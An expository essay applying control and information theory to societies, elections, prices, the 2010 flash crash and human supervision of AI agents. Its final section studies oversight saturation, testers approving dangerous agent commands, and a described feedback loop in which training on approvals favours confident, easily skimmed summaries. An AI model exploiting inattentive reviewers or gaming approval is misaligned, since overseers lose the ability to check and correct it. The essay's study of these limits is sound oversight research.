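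A network is *normal* if AA′ = A′A, as every symmetric network is. Networks in which influence runs mainly one way are strongly *non-normal*. Lindmark and Altafini find that good driver nodes in such networks send out much more influence than they receive. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, report that a single node can steer a ring of any size with bounded control energy if the ring's links are sufficiently stronger in one direction than in the other. Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, show by contrast that a network is hard to steer when all its nodes are about equally central.

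An army is presumably closer to the one-way chain than a circle of friends is. But the controllability Gramian W is also the covariance matrix of the state when random noise enters at the driver nodes, so a hierarchy that amplifies its commander's orders also amplifies his mistakes. Anyone who takes his place can steer it with as little energy as he did.

### What the energy would be in a society

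Yan, Ren and colleagues describe the energy in a social network as the effort of changing a few people's opinions. For a government it might be money, political capital or coercion. Time sets the number of periods and is not an input.

Brainard's work gives some justification for squaring the inputs. He showed that when an instrument's strength is uncertain, the expected squared miss grows with the square of the input. If the errors in different periods are unrelated, control energy is proportional to the risk that the policy adds.

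Squaring is usually wrong for money, since one grant of £2 billion costs the same as two of £1 billion, but squaring makes it twice as expensive. If cost is proportional to size, the best three-period route to a gap of 1 and inflation of 2 uses inputs of 3.70, 0 and −1.37. Political capital may follow neither rule, because a small bill can take as much of a parliament's time as a large one. Ballotta and colleagues survey methods for this kind of problem, which limit how many inputs are in use or how long they are active.

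Coercion is the hardest to fit into the model. Arresting strikers may change how everybody responds to the next order, which would change A and B. Control energy also leaves out what happens on the way to the target, such as the 6.67% boom in the two-period plan. Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, adds that in real networks a controller can often push a variable in only one direction, or not at all. People who manage ecosystems, for example, can usually reduce a species but not increase it. Similarly, governments can destroy trust much faster than they can create it.

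No one seems to have published a Gramian for a real government's instruments. Researchers have calculated many for brain networks and power grids, and some for maps of social networks with assumed dynamics. Even for the brain, the energy calculated for the hardest directions depends partly on a researcher's choice. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes* (2026) adds 0.00001 to every eigenvalue to keep the calculation stable, which caps the energy in any direction at 100,000.

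The closest economic studies do not calculate control energy. Inoue's *Controllability Analyses on Firm Networks Based on Comprehensive Data* (2016) used a map of Japan's suppliers and customers to sort firms into those that a fiscal stimulus should reach directly, those it should reach indirectly and the rest. *Controlling complex policy problems* (2017) turned Jay Forrester's 1971 model of the world's population, industry and resources into a network, but used only the pattern of its links. A central bank could calculate W from its own forecasting model in an afternoon, though the result would inherit the model's errors.

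### An indicator of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI takes over more of the work, and call for ways to measure this loss. They suggest, among other measures, tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The smallest eigenvalue of W could supplement such measures by showing how much effect human decisions still have.

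Suppose a city council sets bus subsidies, and an automated scheduling system that maximises fares moves the buses around in response, so that each decision has half its former effect. The council still makes every decision, so a count of its decisions would not change. But W falls to a quarter of its former size, so reaching any given outcome takes four times as much control energy. The trace of W would also reveal this loss, but it would miss a case in which people gain influence over most outcomes and lose it over one, as in the economy with the stronger instrument.

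Someone would first have to decide whose inputs B describes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no deliberately designed control loop. A fall in the smallest eigenvalue for a single office may be good news, because courts and a free press make it harder for a president to steer a country. The indicator would therefore have to cover the decisions of voters, judges, managers and officials together. It should cover only a short list of outcomes that people care about, such as wages or air quality, because any large model has directions that nobody could ever steer, and the smallest eigenvalue would reflect those. The units also have to stay fixed, since measuring inflation in tenths of a point would change every eigenvalue.

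The calculation doesn't need A and B separately. Each column of Q lists the effects of one unit of some input after a given number of periods, so we only need to estimate how each outcome responds to each kind of decision, period by period. Economists have done this for unexpected changes in interest rates. For most other decisions, the data would need dates, sizes and enough variation unrelated to the outcomes. Without that variation, the decisions would look as useless as the heater in a perfectly controlled room. Experiments could supply it, but Sato notes that ethical and practical limits often rule out repeated large interventions in social networks. The estimates would also have to cover the period before AI systems took on the work, as a baseline for later ones. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many of the economic, cultural and political systems in question have no outside reference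 point for judging how well they serve people.

Errors in the estimates would be a serious problem. In the two-variable economy, if the link between the gap and inflation is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.15, the energy needed to steer in the hardest direction ranges from 8.5 to 73 within one standard error of the estimate. The smallest eigenvalue could fall by half and still be well within the range this error allows.

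## The 2020s: elections, prices and official reports as information channels

A government can have powerful instruments and still not know what people want it to do with them. It learns mostly through ballots, prices and reports. Audrey Tang, the programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister, says that a vote for one of eight candidates is "just three bits of information uploaded every four years", and that a referendum on five questions is five bits. Tang describes democracy as a communication technology with "bandwidth" (how many bits each citizen can send, not control bandwidth) and "latency" (delay).

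A vote that carries three bits every four years supplies one bit every 16 months. A typist working at Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second produces three bits in about a third of a second. By the data-rate theorem, a channel as slow as the vote could at best control one quantity that doubles no faster than every 16 months, and early COVID-19 cases doubled every three days. Tang concludes that governments facing pandemics or AI-generated scams need to hear from people every day or even every hour.

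But three bits is an upper limit, and it applies only to the information a voter sends. The government receives different information, and the information that changes policy differs from both.

### From the ballot to the policy

A vote among eight candidates carries three bits only if each candidate is equally likely to get it. If they get 40, 30, 15, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1% of the votes, each ballot carries about 2.2 bits on average. If nine in ten people vote as they did last time, and the rest spread evenly over the other candidates, someone who knows a person's last vote learns only 0.75 bits on average from the new one.

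Abstaining from a vote also conveys information. *Between order and disorder* (2012) counts three options for each registered voter: a valid vote, a blank or spoiled vote, and abstention. These could yield up to 1.58 bits, but they typically yield about 1 bit in modern elections in the largest cities.

An election gives the government vote totals. If ten million voters each choose one of eight candidates, their ballots make 30 million bits, at three bits per ballot. The eight totals fit into about 150 bits, or 35 if officials round them to whole percentages, and the winner's name takes at most three.

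Adding voters makes the winner's name more reliable, but in a two-candidate race it can carry at most one bit about who would govern better. Suppose each voter independently has a 51% chance of choosing the better candidate. A single vote then carries 0.0003 bits. A majority of 10,000 voters is right about 98% of the time and carries 0.84 bits. A majority of a million is practically always right and carries almost the full bit, so another hundred million voters would add almost nothing. The calculation fails if most voters rely on the same misleading newspaper, because their errors no longer cancel out.

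One person's effect on the result is much smaller. *Voting power* (2010) distinguishes a vote's *control*, the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everyone else's votes are known, from its *informativeness*, the average uncertainty removed by knowing that vote alone. If three people vote by tossing coins, each has half a bit of control, because the other two disagree half the time. With a million and one such voters, each has 0.0008 bits. If the members of a majority party always vote together, any one member's vote reveals the result, but no member has any control over it, because the others have already settled it.

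Much of the information in an election result also arrives before election day. Brody (2025), in *Mathematical Politics*, models voters as learning about candidates from a signal mixed with noise, where σ is the rate at which reliable information becomes available. In a two-candidate race, a candidate with 52% support a year ahead has about a 66% chance of winning if σ is 0.2, and 53% if it is 1.2. At that point, learning who wins would provide nearly one bit of information. On the eve of the vote, if the polls are accurate, the same 52% makes victory practically certain, so the result adds almost no information. The result still gives the winner the authority to govern, which a poll cannot do.

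If both leading candidates would follow the same trade policy, the election gives trade policymakers no information about trade, however citizens vote.

### Would a fuller ballot help?

Computer scientists have studied how much information voters must provide to get a better result. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) measure the information in a ballot, in bits, by the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to fill it in. With eight candidates, naming a first choice takes 3 bits, approving any number of them takes 8, and ranking them all takes 15.3. Each voter has one unit of value to spread over the candidates. They judge a voting rule by its *distortion*, the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total value to the winner's.

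Suppose first choices split almost evenly among eight candidates, and the narrow winner's supporters value every candidate equally, at 1/8. One loser, X, is worth 1 to X's own supporters and 1/2 to the supporters of the other six. The winner's average value per voter is then 1/64, while X's is about 0.52, or 33 times as much. With m candidates, this worst-case ratio grows in proportion to m². Rankings would show X's popularity in this example, but for any fixed method of counting there are other examples where they fail just as badly as m grows, even though they carry more information than first choices.

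The choice of question matters more. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff's *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* proves that keeping distortion down to d with m proposals takes roughly m/d bits per voter, or m/d³ if the organisers may choose the question at random. For 100 proposals and a distortion of 4, that is about 25 bits or 1.6 bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Asking people roughly how much they value each option can also produce lower distortion than a full ranking while using fewer bits.

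If voters prefer whichever candidate is closest to them, the worst case is milder. No fixed procedure can then guarantee a total distance below three times the smallest possible. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) describes a known rule that achieves this limit using a first choice and a veto from each voter, which takes six bits per voter when there are eight candidates. Each candidate starts with a point for every first choice. Voters then take turns to remove a point from the remaining candidate they like least, and the last candidate with any points wins. The rule is slow because each veto depends on the earlier ones. If ten million people took a second each, the vote would last 116 days. The paper's own method has groups vote in parallel. With three rounds, it guarantees a total distance of at most five times the smallest possible, and it needs fewer bits than full rankings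 when there are many candidates.

Electing the favourite of one randomly drawn voter requires even less information, only three bits. Chen and colleagues mention that this method gives an expected ratio of at most three, though it is hard to imagine a country accepting the result.

These are worst cases, which may be rare. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, point out that the m² result makes counting first choices the best fixed rule, while methods that theorists usually prefer can do arbitrarily badly. They resolve this conflict with a model in which voters choose partly at random.

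### What a price carries

Prices change more often than governments do. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow found in 2004 that half of American consumer prices lasted less than 4.3 months. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson later put the median at 8 to 11 months, excluding temporary sales. A large supermarket stocks around 30,000 products. If each price changes every 4.3 months, and a regular customer could narrow each new price to ten equally likely values before seeing it, the store's prices supply about 760 bits a day, or over a million in four years. The true figure must be lower, because many prices rise together when fuel or wages do, and no customer reads them all.

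Customers send information back by buying. A customer who chooses one of eight cereals every week can send up to three bits a week, or about 630 between elections, while one who always buys the same cereal sends almost none.

Hayek argued that a price is useful because it leaves out so much. Farrell and Shalizi (2012), in *Cognitive Democracy*, object that prices mainly carry information about relative scarcity, which helps little when people need to discover a new solution or persuade each other of one. Different situations can also produce the same price. In Brody's model, the price of an asset is its expected payout given what investors know, adjusted for risk. If investors don't mind risk, an asset that is certain to pay 60 and one with a 60% chance of paying 100 (and otherwise nothing) both cost 60.

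Prices also weight people by what they can spend. Suppose a town has one empty building. Ninety poor households would each pay up to £5 a month for a clinic there, and ten rich ones would each pay up to £60 for a gym. The gym could raise £600 a month and the clinic only £450, so the gym would win in a market, but the clinic would win a vote by nine to one. Votes don't record how strongly people feel. Prices partly do, but they also reflect wealth, and the total alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

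### Attention as the scarce resource

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, argue that governments are shorter of attention than of information, which lobbyists, think tanks and agencies compete to supply. For example, policymakers had plenty of signs of trouble at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated them as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

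Officials can receive more information than they have time to consider. In 2017 America's telecoms regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. At one minute per comment, 200 people would have needed about a year of full-time work to read them all. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. In the 2024 fiscal year, the country's roughly 700 immigration judges completed about 700,000 cases, or about four per judge per working day, and more than three million cases were still waiting.

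Jones and Baumgartner's theory describes what this shortage does to policy. If officials combined many signals and adjusted policy in proportion, yearly budget changes would form a bell curve, as sums of many independent influences usually do. They tested this against inflation-adjusted changes in American budget categories from 1947 to 2003. The typical category grew by about 4% a year, but the distribution had a much taller peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, because most changes were tiny and a few were enormous.

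Baumgartner's lecture slides contain a simple model of this. The government's response R to a signal S is

R = βS if S plus the accumulated earlier signals exceeds C, and R = λS otherwise

Suppose λ is 0.1, β is 1 and the threshold C is 5. A problem that produces a signal of 1 every year gets a response of 0.1 in each of the first five years and a response of 1 in the sixth.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) gives the example of Social Security, America's public pension scheme. Between 1939 and 1950 Congress made only two very minor changes to the scheme, although presidents and commissions kept asking for reform. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77%, and real spending on the scheme grew by 25% and then 37% in the next two budget years.

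They also compared 15 data sets, totalling 305,486 observations, on elections, hearings, laws, budgets and share prices. For each they measured *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with a tall peak and fat tails. Kurtosis was above 3 in every data set, and it was higher where decisions took more effort, as passing a law does compared with holding a hearing. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same sort of pattern in the budgets of many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential.

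The pattern is well established, but limited attention isn't the only possible cause. Jones and Baumgartner pooled different budget categories because each has only a short record, and pooling can itself produce fat tails. Suppose 95% of categories have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the rest have one of 50. Even if every category follows a normal distribution, the pooled kurtosis is about 42. Large outside shocks matter too. American defence spending from 1800 to 1988 has a kurtosis of 66, according to the slides, and wars must explain much of that.

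Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2016) wrote in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* that the link to information processing was still unsubstantiated. They tested it by comparing American media coverage with later congressional hearings, and reported an effect out of proportion to the amount of coverage. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) cautioned against using a type of graph that many researchers had relied on to infer that budget data follow an exact mathematical law.

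In control terms, this pattern means a government's gain is near zero most of the time and then suddenly high. If its figures are out of date when it finally reacts, it is likely to overshoot.

### Messages that fade on the way

A report has to reach people before they can pay attention to it. *Controllability of the Voter Model* (Toupance, Lefèvre and Chopard, 2019) calculates how much of a message survives as it passes from person to person. In the model, people stand in a line and hold opinion 0 or 1. At each step, each person picks either their own opinion or their left-hand neighbour's and adopts it, or, with a small probability ε, adopts the opposite opinion. A controller fixes the first person's opinion at 1.

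Without noise, everybody ends up at 1. With noise, the probability that person i holds opinion 1 settles at

½ + ½ e^(−i/ℓ), where ℓ = 1 / ln[(1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)]

The *control length* ℓ is the distance over which influence fades. It is 25 people with 1% noise and five with 5% noise. To steer a line of 500 people with 1% noise, the controller would need to hold about 20 people's opinions fixed, spaced along the line. Liu and colleagues' matching method would require a single driver node for this line. Toupance and colleagues stress that a path of influence isn't enough for control when there is noise.

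They also treat the line as one of Shannon's channels, using a simpler version in which each person copies only the neighbour, with error probability ε. After m steps the chance of an error is ε_m = ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)^m], and the channel's capacity is

C_m = 1 + ε_m log₂ ε_m + (1 − ε_m) log₂(1 − ε_m)

With 1% noise, the capacity is 0.92 bits per message after one step, 0.56 after ten, 0.28 after 25 and 0.01 after 100. The controller can make up for this by repeating the message, but that takes time.

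A report passed up through an office hierarchy resembles a noisy communication line. If each of five levels has a 5% chance of turning a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse, only 0.27 bits of a one-bit report survive. With two levels, 0.55 bits survive. Officials don't make errors at random, though. If they always soften bad news, a minister who knows this can allow for it, but correcting random noise requires repetition.

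### Voters who don't look

Voters also ration their attention. *The Politics of Attention* (Hu and Li, 2018) models a voter who weighs the benefit of a better-informed choice against a cost proportional to the mutual information between the candidates' policies and the vote. Candidates differ in type, such as moderate or radical, and voters can't tell a candidate's type without paying attention.

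A hypothetical voter leans towards candidate A. Candidate B would be better than A by 1 if B is moderate and worse by 2 if B is radical, and both are equally likely. If following the news lowers the voter's benefit by 2 for every 1.44 bits of information, it is barely worthwhile. If it lowers the benefit by 3, the voter ignores the news and always votes for A. In that case, doubling the stakes to +2 and −4 makes the news worth following again.

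Hu and Li prove a general version of this. As attention takes more effort, only outcomes with larger differences between a candidate's possible policies still hold voters' attention. They call the result attention-driven extremism. A distracted electorate won't necessarily get extreme policies, because outcomes that voters ignore also remain possible.

### Objections to counting bits

A one-bit decision can be trivial or have large consequences. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was one such decision, and it occupied the country's governments for years. One bit left much unspecified, including whether Britain should stay in the single market after leaving. An evenly split vote has the highest entropy and gives the least clear instruction. *Application of information and complexity theories to public opinion polls* (2007) puts the entropy of Italy's nearly tied April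 2006 election at one bit, the same as a fair coin toss.

Elections are only one of several channels. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it can distinguish around 16 levels of support, or four bits per yes-or-no question. Twenty such questions a month would supply up to 3,840 bits in four years, though most of those bits would repeat what the last poll found. Protests, letters and court cases add more, and protesting takes effort, which reveals something about how much the participants care. Tang makes the same point about Taiwan's online consultations, which last between a week and 60 days.

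Voters may not need to send much information if they choose good delegates. A few bits can select a regulator that then makes thousands of decisions, as with Ashby's voltage stabiliser. Coarse messages can also work well in auctions. According to *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* (2022), a one-bit auction can achieve an average welfare of 0.648 with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One bidder reports whether their value is above 1/3, and the other whether theirs is above 2/3. The result is 97% of the 0.667 that an auctioneer who knew both values exactly would achieve on average.

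The prospect of the next election also influences delegates even when voters send no message. A politician who expects to lose votes by closing a hospital may keep it open, and no ballot will record that. This influence is strongest on issues that voters notice and can trace to somebody. It offers little protection against a problem that builds up unseen and doubles several times before the next election.

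Most estimates, including Tang's, give a channel's capacity, which is usually more than the channel actually carries. The calculated figures in the table depend on their stated assumptions, and other reasonable assumptions would change some of them severalfold.

| Channel | Bits | Published or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| One vote among eight candidates | 3 every four years | Published: Tang |
| Referendum on five questions | 5 per voter | Published: Tang |
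| Whether and how a registered voter takes part, in the largest cities | About 1 per election | Published: *Between order and disorder* |
| Evenly split two-way election | 1 per vote | Published: *Application of information and complexity theories to public opinion polls* |
| One vote among eight unequal candidates | 2.2 | Calculated from the invented vote shares |
| The same choice, knowing the person's last vote | 0.75 | Calculated: nine in ten repeat their vote |
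| All the totals from ten million ballots | At most 150 | Calculated: eight candidates |
| Name of the winner | At most 3 | Calculated: eight candidates |
| Supermarket prices | About 760 a day | Calculated: 30,000 products, ten likely values each, changes every 4.3 months |
| One shopper's weekly choice of cereal | At most 630 in four years | Calculated: eight brands |
| Yes-or-no report passing through five offices | 0.27 | Calculated with Toupance and colleagues' formula: 5% error at each level |
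| Whether a programme's budget jumps | 0.29 a year | Calculated: one jump in 20 years on average |

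## 2010 to 2026: human supervision of systems that run at machine speed

Voters may wait years for a chance to correct a government, which is tolerable because most of what a government does changes slowly. People have far less time to correct trading programs. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the *flash crash*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated it together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects what their staffs published. Their final findings, from September 2010, centre on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

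### Twenty minutes of selling

Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and buyers were already scarce. Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds. This is the sequence in the findings, in New York time:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
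| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had accumulated, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 net, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
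| From about 2:45 | Many automated traders withdraw from individual shares, some of which change hands at one cent and others at $100,000 |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most prices are back to reasonable levels |

The fund's program sold contracts at 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. That rule would be sensible if heavy trading always meant plenty of buyers, but high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. The program included those trades in its volume count, so it sold faster just as real buyers disappeared. At 9%, this kind of selling keeps increasing if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 trades in the next minute.

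The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same minutes, all longer-term sellers together sold about 80,000 contracts net, and longer-term buyers took only 50,000. The fund had made a sale this large once before, but it took five hours and people placed some of the orders. This time, the manager could have set a price limit or told the program to check back partway, but did neither, according to Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*, a blog post on the findings.

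The five-second pause ended the fall in the E-mini. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, a person can take in about 50 bits in that time, enough to notice the halt and enter an order but not to find out why the price fell. Programs probably made better use of the pause. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' explanation that a pause lets traders rethink their strategies and algorithms reset their parameters.

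### Halting a market

In June 2010 the SEC approved *circuit breakers* for individual shares, starting with companies in the S&P 500. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), all American exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. From 2013 exchanges replaced these with a rule that blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price, and halts trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Market-wide breakers stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and end trading for the day if it falls 20%. The 7% breaker halted the market on four days in March 2020.

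In the model of an epidemic, no gain can control the outbreak once the growth rate times the delay exceeds 1. A trader who needs two minutes to understand a price fall that accelerates within seconds is in the same position. A trading halt leaves the trader's delay unchanged but stops the price from moving until the trader has caught up. Like the train driver's "stop", it requires no diagnosis. It is acceptable because closing a market for five minutes usually does little harm.

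How long a pause should last depends on what people need it for. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee say that five seconds worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a big news event. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then dropped it. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, so the breaker may have sped up the falls it was meant to stop.

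Smaller events of this kind end before anyone can halt them. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and early 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or about 14 per trading day. They counted only cases in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8%. They cited evidence that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that she is in trouble. They saw the events as a sign of a market in which only machines interact. Anton Golub and colleagues attributed most of a similar set of events to a type of order that trades on one exchange without regard to prices on the others. Whichever explanation is right, people can supervise such events only by setting rules in advance.

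### Longer runs and longer reviews

Supervisors of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line, seldom have to act within milliseconds. A person could usually review any one action in time, but perhaps not all of them, and might not be able to judge the ones they did review. Pausing an agent gives a reviewer enough time to react, but the queue of actions to review is just as long when the pause ends. Extra reviewers can clear the queue, but they don't help if none of them understands the work.

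METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete by themselves. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold rise each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, mostly in software.

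The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Work outside the tests is also messier, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates on METR's scale at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

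The fan-out formula (neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one) shows how longer runs affect a supervisor. For an agent, interaction time is the time the supervisor spends reviewing the result and setting the next task.

| Agent works alone for | Review takes | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 8 hours | 10 minutes | 49 |
| 8 hours | 40 minutes | 13 |
| 8 hours | 160 minutes | 4 |

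One person can supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than run time. Faster agents don't help. If the agent in the third row finishes in one hour instead of eight, and the review still takes 40 minutes, the fan-out drops from 13 to 2.5. The person still finishes one task every 40 minutes, because review time is the limit in both cases.

In ordinary use, long runs were still rare in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before a person stepped in. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and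 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions for testing code or for directing other agents or automated pipelines made up 5% of the total, but the data exclude the many runs that involve no person.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now spend time on "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. According to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

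### Reviews that fall behind

The most detailed measurements come from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

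The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Because the total had more than tripled, the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment still rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number without one quadrupled. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Each person seems to have had a nearly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra pull requests were left to software or approved without comment.

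Reviewers of scientific papers may be in a similar position. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful research, which was reasonable while good writing took effort. In control terms, the prose is an output that now carries very little information about the state, which here is the quality of the research, so Kostakos wants reviewers mostly to disregard it.

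### Approving without reading

A reviewer can also keep up with a fast system by approving its requests without checking them. Claude Code normally asked its users for permission before risky steps, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of these requests. To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a permission request, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

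Fatigue or habit can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. They may not have read it, may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared because the code wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own projects might do better. Claude Code's users did reject 39% of the plans it proposed, perhaps because they find a plan easier to judge than a line of code that carries it out.

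Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond inattention, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They update Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. They cite a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. Another study they cite found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. In a third, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

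This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Mitchell and colleagues make. The colonoscopy study compared two periods, so other changes in the clinics may explain part of the difference. The essay-writing study did not test supervision. The developers' shortcuts show how people supervise agents, but not that their ability to do so has declined. To show a decline, researchers would have to test the same supervisors several times over months or years, each time without AI.

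Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which would be an example of Goodhart's law with the reviewer's approval as the target. Companies train models partly on people's approval. If a tired supervisor's approvals count as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make supervisors even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, check related actions in one batch, and regularly do some of the work without AI. Managers could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, as airports do by projecting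 images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Such tests are worth having because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this "oversight saturation" can set in long before anything visibly goes wrong.

### Checking by software and by sample

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), far more than the testers did. The testers refused only six that it had let through, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic sells the product, a model graded the sessions, and users who chose the automatic check may have differed from the rest. Even so, the gap in the experiment is too large to dismiss, though Anthropic still recommends human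 review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the shift to AI review did not increase the share of changes that developers later reversed. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures can miss defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may find the shift harder.

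AI has done well as an addition to human judgment in scientific reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after a trial at a large AI conference, 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a person would have caught. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) covers reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 81.8% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would and is more likely to miss the same errors as the first.

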